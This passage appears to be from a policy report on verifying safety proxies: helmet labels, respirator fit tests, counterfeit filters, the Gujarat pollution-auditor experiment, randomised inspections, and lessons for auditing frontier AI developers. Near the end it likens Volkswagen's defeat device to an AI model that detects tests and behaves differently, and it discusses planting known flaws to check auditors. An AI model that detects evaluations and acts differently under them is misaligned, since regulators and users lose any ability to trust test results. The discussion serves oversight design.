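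Testing a helmet to prove a single violation would cost far more than the fine. A Washington State ticket for riding without a proper helmet carried a $66 fine in 1995. Even after adjusting for inflation, a city would need about twenty such fines to pay for one set of laboratory tests at NHTSA's 2015 price. The city could reuse the result against other riders wearing the same model, but many small firms seem to make or import novelty helmets, so the next rider may well have a different one.

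Washington's courts considered a related question, whether a rider could know what the law required. In 1990 the state ordered all riders to wear a helmet that conformed to State Patrol rules, and the Patrol's rule was a single sentence adopting the federal standard. Police then ticketed Jack Maxwell and Josh Sanaski, who were both wearing helmets. In *State v. Maxwell*, Judge Munson (1994) held the law unconstitutionally vague. An ordinary citizen would have to find the standard, 16 pages of test procedures, diagrams and charts in the federal code, and even then could not tell which helmets met it.

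The court also reversed the judgment against a third man, Edwin Fisher, even though he had been riding without a helmet. Any officer could check whether a rider was wearing a helmet, but the state had made the duty to wear one depend on a standard that only a laboratory could apply. For a time, the state could enforce neither the duty nor the standard.

Two years later, in *City of Kennewick v. Henricks*, Judge Thompson (1996) restored the requirement to wear a helmet of some kind, which officers could check by sight. The statute plainly imposed that requirement even if it was unclear which helmets qualified, so bareheaded riders could not complain that it was vague. The State Patrol had meanwhile rewritten its rule to list what helmet labels had to contain, including the maker's name, the model, the size, the date of manufacture and the "DOT" symbol. Justice Guy (1998) upheld the new rule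 for the state supreme court in *City of Bremerton v. Spears*. The court declined to consider John Spears's argument that officers might stop riders whose helmets were legal, because Spears, whom police had cited five times, had not been wearing a helmet.

The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.37.530* now defines a motorcycle helmet as a hard shell with padding, a strap and a label from the manufacturer certifying that it meets the federal standard. The definition is fair to riders, who can check these features in a shop, and it gives officers something definite to inspect. A sticker that the rider bought separately does not count, because the certification must come from the manufacturer, so an officer may have to prove who attached the label.

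### A label that is harder to copy

Under NHTSA's 2011 labelling rule, one generic sticker would no longer work for every helmet. Anyone selling copied stickers would have to name a real manufacturer and model, and would find it harder to claim that the letters on the sticker stood for something innocent.

The agency had also wanted makers to cover the label with a clear coating, so that a sticker added later would stand out. Commenters pointed out that anyone could spray a clear coat over a sticker. The coating would not suit helmets with matt, cloth or leather exteriors, and on many others it would cost $0.60 to $1.00, whereas NHTSA had assumed $0.02. The agency dropped the idea.

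Old helmets undermined what remained of the rule, since riders could go on using the old label. NHTSA suggested that each state could close this loophole by accepting, at some point, only helmets with the new label. That would have been easy to enforce, but people with older, genuinely certified helmets would have had to replace them or break the law.

NHTSA predicted that the new label would lead 5 to 10 per cent of novelty-helmet wearers in states with universal helmet laws to switch to compliant helmets. About 12 per cent of riders wore novelty helmets, so the predicted change was 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. That is far too small for the survey to detect, because its figures can move by ten points in a year. The similar results for 2011 and 2023 therefore do not show that the label failed, but they do show that it came nowhere near ending the use of novelty helmets, unless some other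 change hid its effect.

### A check that police could make

The liner-thickness test that NHTSA proposed in 2015 was better, because riders could not fake a thick liner with a sticker. The agency first considered comparing helmets by weight or outside dimensions, but a large novelty helmet can be as big and heavy as a small certified one. It then measured the liners of 30 helmets on sale in 2009 and 2010. The certified helmets had energy-absorbing liners at least 25 mm thick, while the novelty helmets had no such liner or one less than 15 mm thick. NHTSA proposed a minimum between the two, 19 mm, and a minimum of 25 mm for the liner and shell together.

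For the compression check, an officer would have pressed on the liner. An impact-absorbing liner is usually stiff polystyrene foam, which does not give under light pressure. The helmet would have failed if a force of no more than 5 pounds (22 newtons), spread over an area about the width of a pencil, dented the liner by 2 mm. One novelty helmet in NHTSA's sample gave way by 15 mm. A complete kit, with a pin, a caliper and a force gauge, cost about $265. An officer without a gauge could have squeezed the liner between thumb and finger.

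To defeat this check, a rider would have needed a thick, stiff liner, which is much of what makes a helmet protective. A label, by contrast, costs the same to copy however bad the helmet is. The most useful lesson of the proposal seems to be that cheating on a proxy should cost nearly as much as providing the protection.

The sample of 30 was small. In its 2014 analysis of costs and benefits, *FMVSS No. 218, Motorcycle Helmets*, NHTSA again assumed that 5 to 10 per cent of novelty-helmet wearers would switch, but called the change in behaviour difficult to predict. On that assumption, the rule would have saved 12 to 48 lives a year, at a cost of $1.2 million to $1.8 million for new helmets and police tools. The benefits would have far exceeded the cost even if the true effect had been a tenth as large.

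The proposal drew 343 comments, and NHTSA reported that almost all the individual commenters opposed it. Most of them objected to helmet laws or to government regulation in general and did not discuss the test. The organisations that commented, apart from motorcyclists' advocacy groups, supported the proposal, though some had technical or practical concerns. A helmet maker worried that a minimum thickness would hold back innovation, while other commenters accepted that thinner liners did not seem feasible. Several commenters found the tools impractical. That objection is fair for roadside checks, where an officer would have to push a pin into a rider's helmet beside a busy road, but it is weaker for use in court, which NHTSA had also intended.

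When NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 30 May 2025, it said it would train officers to recognise novelty helmets and tell the public more about the benefits of certified ones. Training may help officers decide whom to stop, but it does not produce a measurement for use in court.

The withdrawal also ended a part of the proposal that did not depend on the police. NHTSA had wanted to define a motorcycle helmet by how firms designed, marketed and sold it, so that a seller could not escape the standard with a sticker saying "not for highway use". A motorcycle industry trade group supported the definition as a way to close the loophole for novelty helmets. Laboratory tests are much more useful for enforcement against makers and importers than against riders, because one test covers every helmet of a model and nobody has to prove anything about a rider's sticker. NHTSA believed that the standard already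 applied to novelty helmets, and the definition would have made this explicit. NHTSA said it withdrew the proposal for reasons related to the tools and the screening criteria, but did not explain why it also dropped the definition.

### How much a genuine label proves

All of these remedies assume that a helmet with a genuine certification label is safe. *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Increases To 43 Percent*, an article in the motorcycling magazine RideApart, casts some doubt on this. It reported that a laboratory working for NHTSA tested 167 helmets with "DOT" labels between 2014 and 2019, and that 72 of them (43 per cent) failed on performance and 105 broke the labelling rules. The performance failure rate was 52 per cent in 2014 and 60 per cent in 2018.

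The 43 per cent failure rate counts models, so a helmet that sold a few hundred matters as much as one that sold a hundred thousand. Some of the failures may also have been novelty helmets to which sellers had added a certification label, a practice NHTSA had noticed in shops. The rate therefore cannot be applied to the apparently compliant helmets on the road to conclude that fewer than half of riders in states with universal helmet laws had a helmet that met the standard. A helmet can also fail one test by a small margin and still protect its wearer quite well. Kerns and McCullough's certified group probably included some riders whose helmets would have failed in the laboratory, yet the group had far fewer head injuries than the riders in novelty helmets.

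The label remains a useful but coarse proxy. It also does not show how far a helmet exceeds the minimum. A model that keeps the headform to 150 g and one that lets it reach 390 g for an instant can carry the same label, so a buyer cannot use it to tell them apart.

Makers also seem to have little to fear from a failed test. RideApart counted 12 recalls since 2014, or one for every six performance failures. A firm that makes a substandard helmet runs even that risk only if the helmet is among the few dozen models that NHTSA tests in a year.

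## Filter tests and fit tests of respirators

A respirator protects its wearer only if the filter catches harmful particles and the edge seals against the face, so that air doesn't leak around the filter. Nobody can judge either reliably by looking. A laboratory can measure how well a respirator model filters, but the seal also depends on the wearer's face and how they put the respirator on. Under American rules, a government agency therefore approves each design before sale, which nobody does for motorcycle helmets, and employers test the fit on each worker.

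### Why a good filter is not enough

The N95, the disposable type on which American health workers mainly rely, must stop at least 95 per cent of particles in a laboratory test. Suppose that a tenth of the air a worker inhales leaks in around the edge. He breathes in all the particles in that tenth and 5 per cent of those in the rest:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

So 14.5 per cent of the particles reach him, and the respirator cuts his exposure by a factor of about 7. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, assigns this class of respirator a protection factor of 10. Under its rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations, the respirator should therefore be enough in air at up to ten times the legal exposure limit. In air at that level, the worker with the leak would breathe almost one and a half times the limit.

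A better filter would not help him much. Even a perfect one would only raise the factor to 10, and halving the leak would raise it slightly more. The example understates the filter's performance a little, because the 95 per cent requirement applies to particles of the size most likely to get through. *Assessing the filtration efficiency and regulatory status of N95s* (Plana, Tian and colleagues, 2021) explains this. A real N95 stops a larger share of other particles, but it does not filter air that leaks around it.

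### What an inspector can check

*Respiratory Protection in a Time of Crisis*, by Andrews, Powers and colleagues, describes the approval scheme run by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where all of them worked. NIOSH tests a design and reviews the maker's quality control before approving it, and afterwards audits both products and factories. OSHA allows employers to use only approved respirators. According to a NIOSH fact sheet, an approved N95 has an approval number on the facepiece or straps, and anyone can look up approved models in NIOSH's list of certified equipment. A workplace inspector therefore has to judge only whether a respirator is the product named on its label, whereas police officers have to guess whether a helmet would pass a laboratory test.

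OSHA requires employers to provide suitable respirators and run a respiratory protection programme. Before a worker uses a tight-fitting respirator, the employer must test the fit on that worker, using the same make, model and size he will wear on the job, as the trade magazine ISHN explains in *OSHA 1910.134 Appendix A*.

There are two kinds of fit test. In a qualitative test, the tester releases a substance with a strong smell or taste, and the worker reports whether he notices it. In a quantitative test, an instrument measures the concentration of particles outside and inside the respirator while the worker turns his head, talks loudly, bends over and does similar exercises for about seven minutes. The ratio of outside to inside is the fit factor, and an N95 needs at least 100 to pass. That is ten times the protection factor OSHA assigns to it, which leaves a margin for the difference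 between a short test and a working day.

The quantitative test does not depend on the worker's sense of smell or honesty. It can also detect a bad filter, because the instrument counts particles inside the respirator however they got in. A score of 100 requires the filter to stop at least 99 per cent of the particles the instrument counts. A low score does not show whether the filter or the seal was at fault.

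The employer must record the worker's name, the type of test, the respirator, the date and the result, and keep the record until the next test, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respirator Fit Testing Requirements and Procedures* (2004). An inspector can use these records to find workers who never had a test or now wear a different model. The inspector can also look for workers who need a new test because their faces have changed, such as through dental work or an obvious change in weight.

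But a recorded pass is the employer's account of a test it arranged. The inspector cannot tell from it whether the tester followed the procedure, or whether a worker in a hurry falsely denied smelling anything. The employer may discard each record after the next test, so the inspector may also be unable to look for suspicious patterns over several years. He could repeat only a few tests himself, because 5 million Americans in 1.3 million workplaces have to wear respirators, by an old estimate in ISHN.

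The records also don't show how a worker wears his respirator on an ordinary day, which can greatly affect its fit. In late 2020, Inolopú, Mayma and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Fit Testing on Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, tested the respirators that health workers were using at 37 clinics in and around Lima. Only 87 of 263 workers (33 per cent) reached a fit factor of 100. The researchers also took quick readings for 184 of them before and after showing them how to adjust the straps and nose clip, and the share reaching 100 rose from 11 to 39 per cent. Among wearers of one 3M model, it rose from 18 of 47 to 44 of 47. The respirators and the faces were the same, so most of the early failures with that model came from how people had put it on.

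Instruction did little to help wearers of two other models. In the full test, only 1 of 65 wearers of one model passed, and none of the 54 wearers of the other, although both models had NIOSH approval numbers. The nose clips often did not hold the shape of the wearer's nose. Some of these respirators may have been counterfeits, but the researchers could identify counterfeits only of the 3M model. Many had also been in use for hours. The sample was not random, and fit testing was largely absent in Peru, so the failure rates do not apply to American workplaces. But approval of a design is evidently a weak sign that it will fit a particular group of people. An AI developer's own tests are similarly limited when the safety of the finished product depends on how each customer sets it up.

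### The imported respirators of 2020

Boston's teaching hospitals fit-test their staff but rarely if ever measure filtration, according to Plana and colleagues. This is reasonable in normal times, because each hospital stocks about two NIOSH-approved respirator models from a maker it knows.

The COVID-19 pandemic removed that assurance. In March and April 2020, when N95s were running short, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the use of respirators made to foreign standards, and OSHA relaxed its enforcement to match. The standards resembled the American one, but the FDA did not ask for test data before putting Chinese products on its first list. Plana and colleagues found more than a hundred brands and models in the Boston hospitals, many of them donated. One type came in bulk, marked only "KN95", the Chinese counterpart of the N95. When the team tested it, they counted more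 particles behind the filter than in front of it.

NIOSH began testing imported respirators in April. Government agencies, hospitals and other employers sent at least ten units of a model, and NIOSH measured how much of a fine aerosol got through each one.

| Result | 10 April to 6 May | 7 May to 17 August | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units above 95% filtration | 35 (33%) | 104 (41%) | 139 (39%) |
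| All units below 95% | 42 (40%) | 82 (33%) | 124 (35%) |
| Some above, some below | 28 (27%) | 65 (26%) | 93 (26%) |
| Number of tests | 105 | 251 | 356 |

In one sample of ten respirators with identical labels, the best stopped 92 per cent of particles and the worst 5 per cent. Ten units are too few to clear a shipment. If one respirator in twenty is bad, a random ten will all be good about 60 per cent of the time. NIOSH would have needed to test 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one.

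These results do not show what share of all imported respirators was bad. Whoever requested a test chose the units, sometimes taking whatever was available, and buyers may have been more likely to send products they distrusted. NIOSH had no certificates to check the makers' claims against. It tested only the filters, although more than 90 per cent of the models had ear loops instead of head straps. AIHA (2020), an association of workplace health specialists, reported NIOSH's advice not to buy any ear-loop respirator without first testing its fit on several people. Some of the models behind the 139 clean passes may therefore have leaked badly in use.

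The FDA acted on the results anyway. NIOSH usually had them ready within 48 hours of receiving the units, and it published and shared them. NIOSH reported that the FDA removed 57 respirators from its list on 7 May, partly because of these tests. The FDA narrowed the authorisation again in June, and its list of 15 October contained 256 models from 167 makers.

The FDA could probably move this fast because it only had to withdraw a permission, not prove that anyone had broken the law. A test too weak to justify a fine may still be good enough to decide whether hospitals should rely on a product. But an honest maker can lose its market because of ten badly chosen units, and in a shortage some hospitals may have nothing better to buy.

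It is less clear that the shorter list improved the respirators on sale. The share of tests in which every unit passed rose from 33 to 41 per cent, and NIOSH suggested that awareness of its testing might be part of the reason. But a rise of that size could easily be due to chance, and the two periods are hard to compare because federal agencies requested 5 per cent of the earlier tests and 47 per cent of the later ones. Andrews and colleagues add that NIOSH changed its procedure in May to use larger samples and encourage random selection.

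Plana and colleagues also suggested a check that needs no laboratory. They treated a label as fraudulent if it claimed approval under several countries' standards at once, which no respirator's label should do. NIOSH's later tests give this some support. Among models sold as meeting both the European standard and the main Chinese one, all units passed in 9 of 39 tests (23 per cent), compared with 77 of 175 (44 per cent) for models sold under that Chinese standard alone. But the sign is far from conclusive. One respirator in Boston filtered well despite having an FDA logo that it should not have had. Buyers could use such signs to decide what to test first, at least until counterfeiters stop printing the extra claims.

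### Counterfeit filters

NIOSH's approval of a respirator before sale does not protect a buyer who receives a fake. In *Performance Testing of Fraudulent Respirator P100® Filters, Organic Vapor Chemical Cartridges*, Andrews, Kiederer and colleagues (2025) report that NIOSH bought fake replacement parts for 3M respirators from two online marketplaces and tested 20 filters from each of twelve fake P100 products. A P100 filter may let through no more than 0.03 per cent of particles. Of the 240 fake filters, 20 passed, all from the same product, and every filter from the other eleven products failed. All 40 genuine filters passed.

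NIOSH chose these products because they looked fraudulent, so the result does not show how often filters sold online fail. Some sellers had blurred the "P100" mark in their photographs or shortened it to "100", although the filters arrived with the full mark printed on them. The sellers were presumably trying to avoid detection, since NIOSH searches for suspicious listings by keyword.

The worst of the fake P100 filters let through 3 to 4 per cent of particles, which would have been good enough for an N95. If 10 per cent of the air a worker inhales leaks past the filter, he inhales 13.6 per cent of particles with a fake that lets through 4 per cent, and about 10 per cent with a genuine P100. If only 1 per cent leaks, he inhales 5 per cent with the fake and 1 per cent with the genuine filter. The fake therefore increases exposure by the largest proportion for workers whose respirators fit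 well.

Fake cartridges that were supposed to stop both particles and vapours were much worse. All 100 that NIOSH tested for particles failed, and nine let through more than half of the particles. One product let the test vapour through in less than a minute, although the standard requires cartridges to block it for 25 minutes.

Most of these cartridges looked almost identical to real ones. NIOSH advises users to check its list of certified equipment, but a buyer who looks up the part number will find the genuine 3M product and still not know who made the one he has. Buying from a known supplier is probably a better safeguard than examining the part. Even the fake filter that passed every test would be a poor choice, because NIOSH does not audit the factory and the next batch may be different. NIOSH also approves only complete respirators, so fitting a part that the approval label does not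 list makes the whole respirator unapproved.

### Equipment, supervision and injuries

Laboratory tests cannot show how many injuries protective equipment prevents at work, and the field evidence is weak. *Impact of personal protective equipment in preventing occupational injuries* (Santos, Lorente and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 surveys covering 7,612 workers, many in construction and metalworking. Thirteen of the surveys came from Ethiopia. About half the workers (51 per cent) used protective equipment, but the figure varied so much between surveys that the average means little. In four surveys that asked why workers went without, 72 per cent said they had none or that their employer had not provided it, so an inspector who penalised those workers would be punishing the wrong people.

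Workers without supervision had 2.04 times the odds of injury in five of the surveys, and workers without safety training had 1.81 times the odds in six. Santos and colleagues concluded that protective equipment significantly reduces injuries, but their main text gives no pooled comparison between workers who used it and workers who did not, and the figures on supervision and training don't measure its effect.

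It is unclear whether supervision prevented injuries. Santos and colleagues acknowledged that workplaces with good supervision and hazard controls are also more likely to provide equipment and enforce its use, which makes the effects hard to separate. Suppose that 1,000 people work at well-run sites, where 80 per cent have a supervisor and 25 per cent are injured in a year. Another 1,000 work at badly run sites, where 20 per cent have a supervisor and 50 per cent are injured. At each kind of site, supervised and unsupervised workers are equally likely to be injured. Across all the sites, however, 30 per cent of supervised workers and 45 per cent of unsupervised workers are injured. The odds ratio is 1.9, close to the one in the surveys, even though supervision has no effect in this example.

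The surveys also relied on workers' own reports and questioned them only once, so the results may partly reflect employers who added supervision after an accident. Choosing at random which workplaces to inspect more closely would deal with both problems.

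## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

Several governments have used lotteries of this kind, some to help researchers and some for their own reasons. The most informative experiment concerned pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The auditor had to visit in three different seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

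Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported that regulators, auditors and plants all considered audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

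### A different way to choose and pay auditors

Two regions had 473 plants that had to have audits. In 2009 and 2010 the researchers and the board tried a new audit system at 233 of these plants, chosen at random. The other 240 kept the old system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at whatever price it can get | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
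| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

The colleges usually took the repeat measurements, or backchecks, within a couple of weeks of the audit, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. They never audited plants of this class themselves. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned the top rate, and the least accurate quarter earned the bottom rate. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at plants in both groups.

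Under the old system, auditors reported 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limits, but the backchecks found only 56 per cent within them. The difference, 29 per cent of all readings, consisted of false reports of compliance. Such reports were about 80 per cent less common under the new system, but they did not disappear. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backcheck readings.

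In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution when the plant did not choose and pay them. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common water pollutant, which averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, a fall of that size would bring the average down to about 148, still far above the limit. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, and almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth of readings. Accurate audits deterred mainly the worst polluters because the board seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time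 when a reading was over ten times the limit.

The size of the average effect depends partly on a few plants that polluted heavily under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

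### Why the experiment needed a second measurement

Under the old system, 73 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. This pattern alone could not have proved that auditors were lying, because plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. The backchecks ruled out both explanations, since only 19 per cent of the backcheck readings fell in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit.

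Without the colleges' measurements, the board might also have concluded that the reform had failed. Auditors under the new system reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old one, even though the plants they visited were becoming cleaner. Honest reports make a plant look worse at first, so a regulator who judges auditors by how many firms pass will tend to prefer dishonest auditors.

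### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to reveal much when pollution varies so widely.

Duflo and colleagues also doubted that each change would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for someone lenient. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too small to pay for the measurements. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

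Weaker evidence supports two of the parts. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately if a college had recently backchecked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time, but both suggest that auditors cared about the second measurement.

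The board later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised audit scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. 3ie's account gives no figures on how well the permanent scheme has worked. The researchers warned that auditors and backcheckers might eventually start to collude, and the two-year experiment may have been too short to reveal this.

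### Random assignment without backchecks

Italy has tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Mayors there used to choose the auditors who must review each municipality's budget. Under a 2011 reform, a lottery chose each new auditor once the previous one's term ended. Those terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare municipalities that changed early with those that changed later.

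The lottery broke up cosy relationships between auditors and municipalities. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57 per cent won a second term; afterwards, both figures were about 1 per cent or lower. Vannutelli found that municipalities with randomly chosen auditors increased their debt repayments by 9 per cent and their budget surpluses by 8 per cent, mainly by collecting more property tax.

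Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found almost the opposite. In their data, the municipalities' reported finances got worse, especially in places with little social capital (roughly, trust and civic engagement). Accounts there also had fewer of the unusual digit patterns that can indicate made-up figures, which suggests that the earlier figures had been too flattering. Both results could count as success, one because finances improved and the other because auditors stopped hiding how bad the finances were. In Gujarat, a backcheck could distinguish between these possibilities. An Italian municipal auditor, who advises on the budget throughout the year as well as reviewing it, is much harder to backcheck.

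South Korea has a similar problem with company accounts. Since 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years has had to accept one chosen by the regulator for the next three. Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their earnings. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a Korean study of the rule's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average but rose at companies whose previous auditor had served for more than about six years. The results may differ because the studies used different measures, and without repeat audits it is hard to say which to believe.

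The Korean rule also shows why a fixed fee is useful. According to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, just over half of listed companies had an assigned auditor in 2021, either under this rule or for special reasons such as repeated losses, and audit fees had risen sharply. A company that cannot dismiss its auditor has little power to negotiate the fee. Firms that object to the price may then persuade the government to let them choose their auditors again, regardless of how that affects the auditors' honesty. In Italy, large municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees in 2019.

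### Sending more inspectors

Instead of repairing private audits, a regulator can send government inspectors more often. The Gujarat board tested this too, at the same time as the audit reform. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belonged, summarizes the experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 received extra inspections on a random schedule, and the other 479 received only the inspections the board would have made anyway.

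The extra visits roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year per plant to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the study's funders, gave early results showing that inspectors cited more of the plants given extra visits for violations and threatened more of them with closure, but the estimated fall in pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. The final analysis, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), found that these plants had increased their compliance only slightly.

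The main explanation seems to be that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, the only plants likely to face a serious penalty. If one plant in ten is an extreme violator, twenty random visits will find about two. The other eighteen will mostly be to plants that comply, or whose violations are too small for the board to do much about. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised the probability of detection mostly where the penalty was small.

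Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The board's choices were far from ideal because it had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers expected better monitoring to reduce emissions. Officials can use discretion to protect their friends, which is one reason to make some visits random. But in Gujarat, removing discretion from the extra visits wasted many of them.

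Results from workplace safety in the United States are more encouraging. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent and injury costs by 26 per cent relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. But their estimates were imprecise, and the true fall in injury rates could plausibly have been as small as 2 per cent.

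The study was also not fully randomised, despite its title. Officials had chosen firms for inspection by lottery, but the researchers did not know which firms had been entered, so they could not compare those selected with those passed over. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore classed it as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". In the study's favour, injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

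The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery with a known list of entrants, 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports the analysis they had specified in advance. Inspections reduced serious injuries by 4 per cent at the workplaces that received them, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the agency spent about $4,250 to prevent each serious injury.

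Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that OSHA's randomly allocated inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years, more than the 4 per cent estimate. Some of the difference may come from how they treated workplaces that were not drawn in the lottery but were inspected soon afterwards, as about a quarter were. The 4 per cent figure is safer to rely on, because the researchers chose the method before they saw the result.

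Inspectors see a workplace's machinery and records but not next year's injuries, so these studies are some evidence that checking what is visible can improve hidden safety. They also help explain the disappointing result in Gujarat. The federal lottery included only workplaces whose injury rates were already two to four times the national average, so even randomly chosen inspections went to dangerous workplaces. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces with a statistical model. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

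### Few developers and no agreed test

Frontier AI lacks almost every feature that made these experiments possible. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and anyone with the right equipment could measure a plant's pollution. A country might have only six frontier developers and four qualified auditors.

A central fund could still pay the auditors, because that needs neither a large market nor a good test. Random assignment would achieve less. If auditors were drawn anew every year, a developer would have a 58 per cent chance of getting any given auditor at least once within three years. An auditor could no longer win the next audit by being lenient, but it may still hope to sell the developer other services, and its staff may hope for jobs there. Annual rotation would also waste knowledge, since an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and an independent auditor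 who doesn't understand them may be no improvement. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in fields where learning about a client is costly. Vannutelli later found that the Italian reform had larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, which points to the same difficulty.

Backchecks of AI audits could have one advantage over those in Gujarat, because a saved copy of a model does not change and a second team can run the same test on it. In Gujarat, the smoke the auditor had measured was gone by the time a college arrived, and the college's reading might differ from an honest auditor's simply because the plant was running differently that day. Repeating a test on a saved model should make it fairly easy to catch an auditor who invents results or leaves out bad ones, provided the developer hands over the right copy and the second team is not too friendly with the first.

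But a backcheck of this kind shows only that the auditor reported the test honestly. Suppose the best available test catches one unsafe model in twenty. Two honest auditors who independently test an unsafe model will both pass it about 90 per cent of the time. A regulator who pays auditors for agreeing with the backcheck would then give both the bonus, and an auditor who tried a new, more thorough test would risk losing it. Gujarat's bonus worked because the colleges' readings were a good measure of pollution, and nothing comparable exists for many of the most important properties of a frontier model.

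One advantage of having few developers is that a regulator with six firms to watch can visit all of them often and does not have to guess which to inspect. Its staff would still have to decide which models, tests and records to examine. The regulator must also act on what it finds. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the board had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants, so the plants had reason to fear an honest audit.

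Nobody could run the Gujarat experiment on frontier developers to test whether the remedies work. Even 473 plants were too few to separate the effects of the four changes, and 13,251 workplaces were barely enough to detect an effect on injuries, which are common. An experiment on six developers would yield no statistical evidence, especially about catastrophes that may never happen.

A regulator could still test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat, because pollution varied enough naturally and the colleges could measure it. For AI, a regulator could have someone build a known flaw into a model and then ask auditors to examine that model along with ordinary ones. This would show how often auditors find flaws that people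 know how to plant, though these may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

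## Investigations of certified products that failed

Certified products sometimes turn out to be dangerous because of flaws that nobody planted. Investigators can then search a company's files, question its staff and take its products apart, which ordinary inspectors rarely do. Four such investigations, of diesel cars, breast implants, building materials and bulletproof vests, show in unusual detail how a certified product can still fail to protect people.

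### Cars that recognised the test

American regulators tested the emissions of new cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers while instruments sampled its exhaust. Volkswagen's diesels met the standard in this test because their software detected it and turned the full emissions controls on only while it lasted, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. AI developers worry that a model may similarly detect a test and behave differently during it.

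The study that exposed Volkswagen was small. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesels sold in America performed on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars, drove them on set routes in California, and took one nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

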